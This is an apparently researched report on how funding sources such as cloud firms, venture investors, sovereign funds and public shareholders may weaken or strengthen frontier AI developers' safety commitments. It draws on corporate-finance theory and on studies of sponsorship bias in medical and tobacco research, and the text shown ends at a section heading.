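# Can Funding Sources Constrain the Safety Commitments of Frontier AI Developers?

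## Who pays for frontier AI and what the developers have promised

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. The largest have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres, and much of that money comes from outside investors. Most have also promised, in varying detail, to limit what they build, release or sell.

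An investor in a frontier AI developer may gain from a release that a safety promise would delay, but may also lose heavily if a careless release leads to lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop. Funding could therefore weaken or strengthen a developer's safety promises, and we cannot tell from incentives alone which happens more often.

### The promises

A safety commitment is a stated limit or duty that a developer accepts to reduce harm. Developers usually publish their main commitments in a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

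The most common promise is to test models before release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests whether new models can help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the improvement of AI itself, and promises to hold back any model that crosses its "High" threshold until safeguards are in place. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

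Conditions for pausing go further, because they can stop work on a model that nobody outside the company has seen. In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do so unilaterally. Its current position appears in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as accepting outside evaluators within the company but committing to a broader slowdown only if the rest of the industry joins in.

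Some commitments restrict what customers can do. Anthropic prohibits the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and it kept those bans during a dispute with the US Department of War in 2026. Other commitments concern what developers publish. With each major model, OpenAI publishes a "system card" that describes test results, known risks and safeguards.

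Some developers have also promised a share of their staff or computing power to safety research, but the best-known of these commitments has lapsed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

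Testing and publication are now partly legal duties. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Conditions for pausing, most bans on use, and any fixed share of computing remain promises, although OpenAI also accepted binding safety conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025.

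The California statute largely lets each company decide what its framework says. A developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A company under financial pressure can therefore avoid breaking the law by changing its framework first, so the wording of frameworks matters as much as compliance with them.

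### The funders

Cloud and chip companies supply the largest sums. Most are strategic investors, meaning they are also suppliers, customers or competitors of the developer they fund. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group. A month later OpenAI (2026) closed the round at $122 billion, so other investors committed roughly $12 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Microsoft, an earlier backer, held 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, according to Nolan's *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025), but that figure predates the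 2026 rounds.

Anthropic has the same kind of backer. At its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The two had invested about $51 billion between them. Anthropic has committed to pay more than four times that amount for computing, at least $121.3 billion to Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity it has reserved. Both companies therefore profit from Anthropic's growth as shareholders and as suppliers of computing, while selling rival models. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

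Part of the money is debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes from the chip designer Broadcom that pay Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its promised investment to revenue targets. Terms like these reward fast sales, whatever the funder thinks about safety.

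Venture firms and asset managers are the most numerous backers, but in the latest rounds they are far from the largest. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) lists Spark Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Sequoia among Anthropic's backers. Entrepreneur India's *OpenAI Raises USD 122 Bn to Boost Next Phase of AI* (2026) lists Andreessen Horowitz, TPG, T. Rowe Price, BlackRock, Sequoia and Fidelity in OpenAI's March round. These firms mostly want to sell their shares at a profit eventually, and they have no cloud contract to protect. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's institutional backers provided more than $90 billion in the first months of 2026 alone, but it did not separate venture capital from the rest.

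State-linked funds, which governments own or direct, hold stakes in both companies. Anthropic's backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI's March round included Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX. Emirati money became more prominent that autumn. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that in October investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue were leading a new OpenAI round of up to $30 billion while the company negotiated for computing capacity there. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* that the first $11 billion arrived in early November, with MGX and SoftBank taking part. A few days later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion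 Valuation* (2026).

Several developers hardly depend on funding rounds because a parent company pays for their work. Alphabet finances Google DeepMind from its advertising and cloud businesses, and Meta pays for its models in much the same way. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In these cases the funder exerts influence through an ordinary budget, and little of that influence is publicly documented.

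Founders usually matter more for their votes than for their money, though Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early work. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this arrangement with founder control at other companies and counts five classes of common stock, one of which the public can buy.

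Public shareholders are the newest source of funding for the specialist AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing, a record that beat the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would be public in 2027, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that listing at that time would be "ill-advised."

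| Developer | Main sources of money | Stock-market position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other chip firms; venture firms; funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi; public shareholders | On Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft; MGX and Temasek; venture firms and asset managers | Private, with a listing planned for 2027 |
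| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, its parent | Public through Alphabet |
| Meta | Its own advertising revenue, and borrowing | Public, with Mark Zuckerberg in control of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent; earlier backers included Nvidia and funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi | Public through SpaceX since June 2026 |
| Mistral (2025 position) | ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines; venture firms; Nvidia; the French state bank Bpifrance | Private |
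| DeepSeek (2025 position) | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Private |

A backer without a vote can still have influence if a developer badly needs its next payment, and a list of investors does not show that need. Before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can risk disappointing a single investor, but its future bills far exceed its cash. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, and Mowshowitz estimates all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

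OpenAI looks more exposed. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, compared with net revenue running at about $50 billion a year. Both companies must keep growing quickly to meet obligations of this size, even if no investor ever complains about a safety test.

### Investors and customers

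An investor owns a claim on the company, while a customer only buys from it and can take its business elsewhere. The distinction matters most for governments, which are both investors and customers. Abu Dhabi's fund owns part of OpenAI. The US Department of War was a customer of Anthropic and held no shares when it demanded to use Claude without the company's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk. According to the chronology in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

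A customer can still put pressure on a company through its shareholders. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the US military, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, initially declared that no military contractor could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic disputed that he had the power to do this. If the order had held in that form, some of the company's biggest shareholders would have had to choose between their Pentagon business and their investment, giving them a strong reason to ask Anthropic to give way. A study that looked only at what shareholders themselves want would miss that this pressure came from a customer.

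Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both shareholders in Anthropic and sellers of its models. In 2023 Anthropic made 11% of its sales through their cloud marketplaces. Between January and September 2026 the share was roughly 44%, as Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus. The three companies keep a fee and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. If one of them objected to a delayed release, it might be acting as a shareholder concerned about a falling share price or as a seller with no new model to offer. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops competing models, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing. A supplier on that scale may have leverage without owning any shares.

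### What counts as a constraint

A funding source constrains a developer's commitments when the developer makes different commitments, or applies them differently, than it would have with other money. The developer may weaken a commitment, never make it, or keep it on paper without applying it. A funder can also constrain a commitment by strengthening it, for instance by refusing to invest in a company without a serious testing programme. Nolan attributes part of Anthropic's popularity with business customers to its focus on safety, and an investor who agrees has a commercial reason to protect that reputation.

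It is hard to tell how funding affects a developer's commitments, because nobody can observe what the developer would have done with different funding. Anthropic clearly weakened a commitment when it retreated from its pause promise, but investors are only one possible cause. Others are fear of falling behind rivals and a change of mind about whether pausing alone would help. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing for safety research raises the same difficulty, since product teams wanted the same chips. Promises never made are even harder to study because they leave no documents. Researchers can only infer them from what similar developers with different backers promised.

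Funders might affect some kinds of decision but not others, so it helps to track research priorities, disclosure and deployment separately. Research priorities are what a developer studies and how much staff and computing it gives to safety. Disclosure is what it publishes about tests, risks and incidents. Deployment is what it releases, when, to whom and for which uses. Outsiders can check disclosure fairly easily by comparing the dates of safety reports and releases. They can see a deployment but seldom the argument that preceded it, and companies usually keep secret how they divide their computing.

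A funding source can both improve and worsen the same outcome, such as disclosure. Anthropic's listing obliged it to publish its investors' stakes, computing contracts and conflicts of interest in far more detail than before. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also used the same document to play down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

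## What theory predicts: how an investor can change a decision with or without a vote

Economists and lawyers have long studied the bargain between founders and investors, mostly without AI in mind. Their work suggests four ways an investor might change a developer's safety commitments: selection, formal control, funding dependence and anticipation, of which only formal control requires a vote.

### Four routes and the traces they leave

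Through selection, funders back founders whose plans they already like, so nobody has to change their mind. If most funders prefer fast releases, founders who promise long safety tests stay small or close down, and the surviving companies look as if investors had pushed them to release quickly. A commitment that predates the investment and stays the same after it is a sign of selection. Selection can also favour safety, if cautious funders seek out cautious founders.

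Investors exercise formal control through votes, board seats and vetoes. An investor with enough of these can replace a chief executive, block a budget or refuse to approve a policy. Formal control is the easiest kind of influence to trace because companies record votes and appointments, though private companies seldom publish the records.

Funding dependence lets an investor influence a company without any rights, because the company needs another payment and the investor is free to refuse it. The evidence would be safety commitments that loosen when cash runs low or shortly before a funding round closes, with no recorded vote.

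Managers anticipate which ideas funders would dislike and drop those ideas before anyone outside the company hears of them. The investor may never learn that it had any influence, in which case its emails and minutes would contain no evidence of it. A researcher would have to look instead at early policy drafts, accounts from former staff, or differences between companies with different funders.

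### Why control matters

A founder and an investor cannot write a contract that covers every decision a company will face, so economists call such contracts incomplete. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, points out that IBM and Microsoft could not have agreed in 1980 on what to do if the internet took off. A founder and an investor can still agree in advance on who will decide when something unexpected happens. Shareholders usually get votes, while lenders gain power over a company if it fails to repay them.

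*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies how to divide that power between a founder with no money, who cares about more than profit, and a wealthy investor who cares only about profit. Hart illustrates the problem with a project in which the founder owns a tenth of the cash and gets $100 worth of personal satisfaction from continuing it.

If closing the project would save $200, the founder and investor together would be better off closing it. But the founder would carry on, because the founder's share of the saving is only $20 and continuing brings the founder $100 of personal satisfaction. If closing would save only $80, carrying on is better for the pair, but the investor would close the project because the founder's satisfaction is worth nothing to the investor. Whichever of them always had control would make the wrong choice in one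 of the two cases. Aghion and Bolton's solution is to let control depend on events, so that the investor decides when money matters most and the founder decides when personal benefits matter most, as long as the investor can expect to recover the investment.

A founder's concern for safety resembles the $100, in that the founder values it but the investor cannot collect it as money. But safety mainly benefits people outside the company, and the sum that Aghion and Bolton's contract maximises does not include their losses, so a deal that suits both founder and investor perfectly could still be bad for the public.

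Bargaining does not solve the problem either, because only the investor can afford to pay. In the $200 case, the investor could pay the founder between $80 and $180 to close the project, and both would gain, but a founder with no money cannot pay the investor to keep a project open. For the same reason, a developer with little cash would find it hard to compensate an investor for a delayed release.

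Real contracts follow the theory fairly closely. In a study Hart describes, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies and found that investors gained full control when a company did badly and gave up most of their control when it did very well. We should therefore expect investors to have few formal powers over a booming AI developer. The law firm Goodwin likewise reports in *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) that founders of sought-after AI companies are negotiating narrower investor vetoes. Some investors can block a sale of the company only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their money.

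### Money paid in stages

Venture capitalists usually fund a company for a year or two at a time, then decide whether to fund it again. This practice, called staged financing, gives them power that does not depend on votes. The company becomes more dependent on the next payment as it spends its cash, and the existing investor can decline to pay without breaking any promise. The company can look elsewhere, but other funders will wonder why an investor who knows the business well has walked away, and they may offer worse terms or nothing.

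*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) explains that an investor in this position could demand an early release as a condition of further funding. Weiss imagines a company whose board cares only about social value. A safety feature would add 10 points to the social value of the company's first product, but the investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. If the company closes, the social value is zero.

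| Social value without the feature | Social value with the feature | Board's choice with no threat | Board's choice under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | Close | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with feature | Close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with feature | Release without feature | 10 |

In the bottom row, the board gives way to the threat because an imperfect product is better for society than no product. This can happen even if no director is greedy or dishonest. Weiss concludes that only directors who want to minimise risk above all else could ignore such a threat, and that such directors would harm society in other ways.

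The example works only if the investor can credibly threaten to close the company. An investor who did so would lose its own stake, so it may be bluffing, and a company with other willing funders can refuse its demands. Weiss argues that large technology companies have similar leverage over AI startups because they provide computing power as well as cash. A developer might find a new shareholder in weeks, but it may need much longer to move its work to another company's data centres.

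### When a commitment survives

Few real threats are as stark as the one in Weiss's example. More often, managers suspect that keeping a promise will make the next round slightly harder to raise. They will keep the commitment when

S > R + Δp × V

where S is the value managers put on the safety gain, R is the revenue the company loses through delay, Δp is the fall in its chance of raising the next round, and V is what that round is worth to the company. All the amounts are in money, and Δp is a probability.

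Suppose a developer has promised to finish a set of tests that would delay a model by two months. The numbers here are invented. Managers value the safety gain at $900 million, the delay would cost $400 million in sales, and the next funding round is worth $10 billion. If the company has to raise money during those two months, the delay cuts its chance of closing the round by 10 percentage points.

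With three months of cash left, the company has to start raising money right away, so Δp is the full 10 points. With two years of cash, it can usually wait until the model is out and selling. If there is a one-in-five chance that it will need to raise money during the delay, Δp is a fifth of 10 points, or 2 points.

| Situation | Δp | Δp × V | Total cost of keeping the promise | Outcome, with S at $900 million |
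|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months of cash | 10 points | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | Promise broken |
| Two years of cash | 2 points | $200 million | $600 million | Promise kept |
| Three months of cash, funder prefers tested models | −2 points | −$200 million | $200 million | Promise kept |

The managers and the tests are the same in every row. A cash reserve changes the outcome by making the next round less urgent. It may also lower V, because a company that can survive without new money has less to gain from it. In the bottom row, the funder worries about lawsuits or lost customers, so the delay improves the company's chances of raising money, and its dependence on funding supports the promise.

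The other routes also fit the inequality. Selection affects S because funders choose which managers run a well-funded company. Formal control lets investors replace the managers' view of S with their own. Anticipation works through Δp, which the managers have to guess. If they guess too high, they may break a promise that the investor would have been happy for them to keep.

Even a small Δp can matter when a round is very large. With the numbers above, managers break the promise once Δp exceeds 5 percentage points. If the round were worth $50 billion and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to 1 percentage point. In practice, S and R would probably grow with the company too, so a larger round does not always weaken the promise.

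### The argument that profit wins in the end

Several writers believe that these pressures nearly always push the same way. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, argued that ordinary company governance cannot contain the most serious risks from AI. Matteo Gatti, reviewing the article for the legal site Jotwell, explains that investors can get round a company's safeguards by hiring its staff, as Microsoft offered to do when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. A company that did manage to rule out the pursuit of profit would attract less capital than rivals with vaguer rules, so selection would also operate across the whole industry.

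*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) calls this tendency "amoral drift". In its example, a listed company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. If the company is clean, a buyer who cares only about money can offer shareholders, say, $120 and then switch to the dirty method. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't determine the outcome, feels little responsibility for it and sells. A buyer with a conscience who bought the dirty company for $150 and cleaned it up would lose $50.

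Hart and Zingales admit this mechanism is weaker than it was, because American takeover law and company defences now usually give shareholders something close to a vote on a hostile bid. They think some drift remains because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that the main danger comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who are hard to replace and also own a share of future profits. Hostile bids were a lesser danger because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the article was published. Ordinary employees and suppliers want a stable company that will keep paying its bills, but shares give them a reason to favour bigger risks. Startups hand out shares because they lack the cash to pay scarce engineers and cloud companies in full. Venture funds have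 a similar taste for risk, since a few huge successes have to cover many failures.

The article considers remedies, including debt that a company would not have to repay if it met its social goals. It finds too few investors willing to buy such debt and concludes that drift may be inevitable.

Weiss is also sceptical of special company structures but makes a narrower claim, that formal control matters but so does who is most indispensable to the company. Weiss also warns that two companies are too few to support general conclusions. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes its own account of the 2023 crisis at OpenAI as speculation. These arguments make drift plausible but not inevitable. Profit would prevail every time only if Δp were positive and large in nearly every case and developers were short of money most of the time.

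### Shareholders who want more than money

Hart and Zingales describe drift as part of their argument that shareholders often care about more than profit. People who pay extra for an electric car may also want the companies they own shares in to pollute less. Giving them higher dividends to spend on good causes may be a poor substitute, because preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on such questions.

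In their model, a shareholder votes for the cleaner option if the weight they give to harm to others is greater than the lost profit divided by the harm. In the example above, that ratio is $50 divided by $60, so a shareholder would have to care about other people's losses more than five-sixths as much as their own. If the harm were $1,000, any weight above one-twentieth would be enough. Where an AI accident could do enormous damage, even mildly conscientious shareholders should vote for caution if they believe the danger is real.

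There is some evidence that shareholders act this way. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, note that shareholders sometimes push companies to take environmental and social measures that may reduce the companies' market value. But the theory applies only if people have a vote and feel responsible for the result. Ordinary savers have little say at OpenAI, for example, because companies, funds and staff hold most of its shares.

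Hart and Zingales also consider a company whose only rival has already chosen the dirty method. If the company stays clean, it may lose the whole market to the rival, which may do more damage than the company would have done. A shareholder who cares deeply about harm could therefore vote for the dirty option. A developer that refuses to pause alone uses much the same reasoning.

Another reply to the drift argument relies more on investors' self-interest. Hart and Zingales observe that investors who own a little of everything care about the total value of their holdings, not the price of one share. To use invented numbers again, if a pension fund owns 5% of an AI developer and 5% of every other listed company, a delay that costs the developer $400 million costs the fund $20 million. If the delay also cuts the chance of a $5 trillion loss across the rest of the market by a tenth of a percentage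 point, it reduces the fund's expected loss by $250 million.

This gives large funds a financial reason to support safety, but they may not act on it. A fund that spends time and money pressing for caution bears the whole cost, while every other investor shares the benefit. Nobody can confidently measure a tenth of a percentage point of catastrophic risk. The largest backers of AI developers also don't resemble the pension fund. Amazon, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose less if one of them delayed a model and customers moved to the other. But it also sells computing to both, and might lose sales if both slowed down.

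### Safety as something customers buy

Profit can encourage safety even if no investor cares about it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms. A travel agency, for instance, might use the provider's model as a chatbot and lose customers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates fees with each firm. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers.

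In the basic version of the model, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider gains from safety indirectly, because it can charge higher fees for a safer product. But each firm keeps part of the benefit in the negotiation, so the provider may spend too little on safety. Suppose a $60 million improvement would save ten firms $10 million each. A provider that could collect only half of those savings would receive $50 million and would not make the improvement, even though the industry as a whole would gain $40 million.

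The firms themselves generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over its rivals. But stronger competition also cuts their profits, and Tsoy finds that total safety spending can fall as a result. In the model, a legal minimum standard never lowers safety spending, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

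Tsoy's results apply to everyday failures such as toxic answers or bad advice, which become less common with more safety training. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes that the firms are alike, and has no investors. Even so, it gives a reason R could be small or negative for some commitments. If customers will pay more for a tested model, the extra revenue may cover the cost of the delay. Firms have less financial reason to prevent harms to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, because no fee reflects what safety is worth to them.

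### What theory cannot settle

These models predict the direction of a pressure under certain conditions, but not its strength at a real AI developer. In the worked example, managers keep their promise if Δp is 4 points and break it if Δp is 6. Nobody outside the company could tell those two cases apart, and the managers themselves may not be able to either. S is even harder to estimate, because safety has no market price and managers have good reason to overstate how much they value it.

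The routes are also hard to separate. According to the study that Hart describes, investors gain formal control when a company is doing badly, which is also when it most needs their money. If a struggling developer then weakened a safety policy, either a new board majority or the fear of running out of cash could explain it. Similarly, if developers with cautious investors make stronger promises, the investors may have changed the developers or chosen ones that were already cautious.

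## Studies of sponsored research: whether the funder changes results, questions and publication

We cannot work out from theory how strong an investor's pressure is, but researchers have measured a similar pressure in medicine. Manufacturers pay for many trials of their own drugs, while governments and charities pay for others, so researchers can compare the two groups. They call a systematic difference in results or conclusions between the groups sponsorship bias.

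### Drug trials and passive smoking

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an international network that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared manufacturers' studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that someone else paid for. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

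| Outcome | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Findings on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
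| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

A risk ratio is the share of industry studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug (an invented figure), a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry studies did. The difference is moderate, and in this example most independent studies favour the drug too.

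Conclusions favor the sponsor more than results do, and the two agree less often in industry-funded studies than in others. For example, a paper on a sponsored trial might report little benefit on the main measure and still describe the drug as promising.

The review's findings on harms are the closest parallel to safety testing, but they are also its least certain. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and the confidence interval runs from far fewer favourable findings in industry-funded studies to nearly three times as many. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on harms as very low in quality, compared with moderate for results and low for conclusions.

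Their search ended in 2015, but newer trials look similar. Siena and colleagues (2023) found in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. That comparison did not include trials with no industry money, and heavily cited trials may be unusually successful.

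The most extreme gap comes from tobacco research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles with contradictory conclusions about the health effects of passive smoking. They tested whether an article's quality, peer review, topic, year or authors' ties to the tobacco industry explained its conclusion. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* reports that only the industry ties did. Articles that found passive smoking harmless were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco funding than those that found it harmful. With only 106 articles, the exact multiple is uncertain, but no plausible error would make it small.

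Tobacco companies stood to lose their whole market if the evidence went against them, while a drug company can usually survive one failed trial. This may explain part of the difference between 1.27 and 90. It also suggests that the size of sponsorship bias in one industry is a poor predictor of its size in another.

### Why good methods did not remove the bias

Lundh and colleagues found no sign that sloppier methods explain the bias in sponsored studies. Industry trials were as good as others at assigning patients at random, hiding the assignment from recruiters, keeping track of patients and reporting the outcomes they had planned to report. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from something the standard checklists do not cover.

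Funders may influence results through the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can follow every rule without testing whether the drug works better than competitors' drugs, which is what patients care about.

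Selective publication is another possible explanation. Some sponsored trials are never published, and others are published with different outcomes from those originally planned. Neither problem is necessarily visible in the published article.

Part of the gap may arise because companies have good reason to pay for large trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work. Their trials would then succeed more often even if everyone involved were honest. Sponsors are not assigned to drugs at random, so the Cochrane figures cannot separate this effect from bias.

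Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 studies, covering 954 animals, of statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The independent studies found the larger benefits, but 18 of 19 industry studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. A company deciding whether to spend heavily on human trials may want accurate numbers from its animal studies, even if its staff describe those numbers generously.

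The gap is wider among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, though only four of them had money from sweetener companies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports favourable results in three of those four and in one of the 23 without industry money. The two groups had similar rates of methodological problems.

### Which questions researchers ask

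A sponsor can also influence science by choosing which questions are studied, even if every study is accurate. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), Alice Fabbri and colleagues found 36 articles on this kind of influence in fields including medicine, food, tobacco and mining. Nineteen compared the topics of industry-funded and other research, and showed that companies favour questions about things they can sell. Medical companies pay for studies of drugs and devices. Food companies pay for studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, and fund less research on whole diets.

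Seven more articles used internal company documents to describe deliberate efforts to steer whole fields towards topics that helped the companies with lawsuits and regulation. The remaining ten asked researchers about their own experience, and some reported drifting towards commercial work after taking industry money. The collection is too varied for a single number comparable to Cochrane's 1.27.

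Fabbri and colleagues also looked at research funded by food companies, but only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail to analyse. About 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and about 10% highly processed food. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, so the research may have been sound, but it also drew attention away from sugary drinks.

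American cigarette makers worked in the same way through the Center for Indoor Air Research, which they founded in 1988. Bero reports that 70% of the centre's peer-reviewed projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved a separate set of the centre's projects themselves, and almost two-thirds of those were about second-hand smoke. Most measured how much smoke people breathed in, not whether it made them ill.

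### When the money suddenly changes

Comparisons between sponsored and independent studies do not show whether funding changes researchers or funders choose researchers who already agree with them. A sudden funding cut unrelated to the researchers' own work comes closer to an experiment.

Babina, He and colleagues (2023), in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied cuts of this kind in US federal funding. They linked grant records from 22 American universities to tax data, patents and publications for about 18,000 people between 2001 and 2017. They then compared researchers in narrow fields whose federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40% with researchers whose fields never had such a cut. Budget decisions in Congress caused the cuts, and the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand.

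After a cut, a researcher's total funding fell by 14%. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any, so companies replaced part of the lost money. A researcher's chance of founding a high-tech startup fell by about 80% of its average level. Publications fell by about 15%, with the largest losses in basic and highly cited work. A researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled.

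Babina and colleagues think the funding contracts matter most, since a shortage of money alone would not explain more patents. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their findings or start a company based on them, while corporate sponsors typically demand rights over the results. When a private firm owned a patent from this research, it had also funded the work in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

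All the effects came from researchers who had not won a new award shortly before the cut. Those with recent grants could wait, like the developer with two years of cash. This is the best evidence so far that dependence on funding, not just who the funder is, changes what people produce. But Babina and colleagues measured startups, papers and patents, so their results do not show whether companies' money made the findings more favourable.

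An older cut had similar effects over a longer period. Gross's *Retreating from Science* describes how political pressure reduced US military funding for universities by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Young scientists who had depended on this funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some became more likely to patent, but science-linked innovation in the affected technologies appears to have declined overall.

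Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to change direction even slightly. The study used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to see how scientists responded to grants for specified topics. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract does not repeat this figure, so it is best read as a rough indication.

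If scientists are this hard to move, a funder will usually find it cheaper to choose those who already work on convenient topics. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". The funder picks sympathetic researchers from a varied field and does not interfere with their work. The extra money advances their careers, and some become editors and reviewers who judge other researchers. Nobody has to change a finding, just as investors who select founders need not change anyone's mind.

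### Whether readers allow for the sponsor

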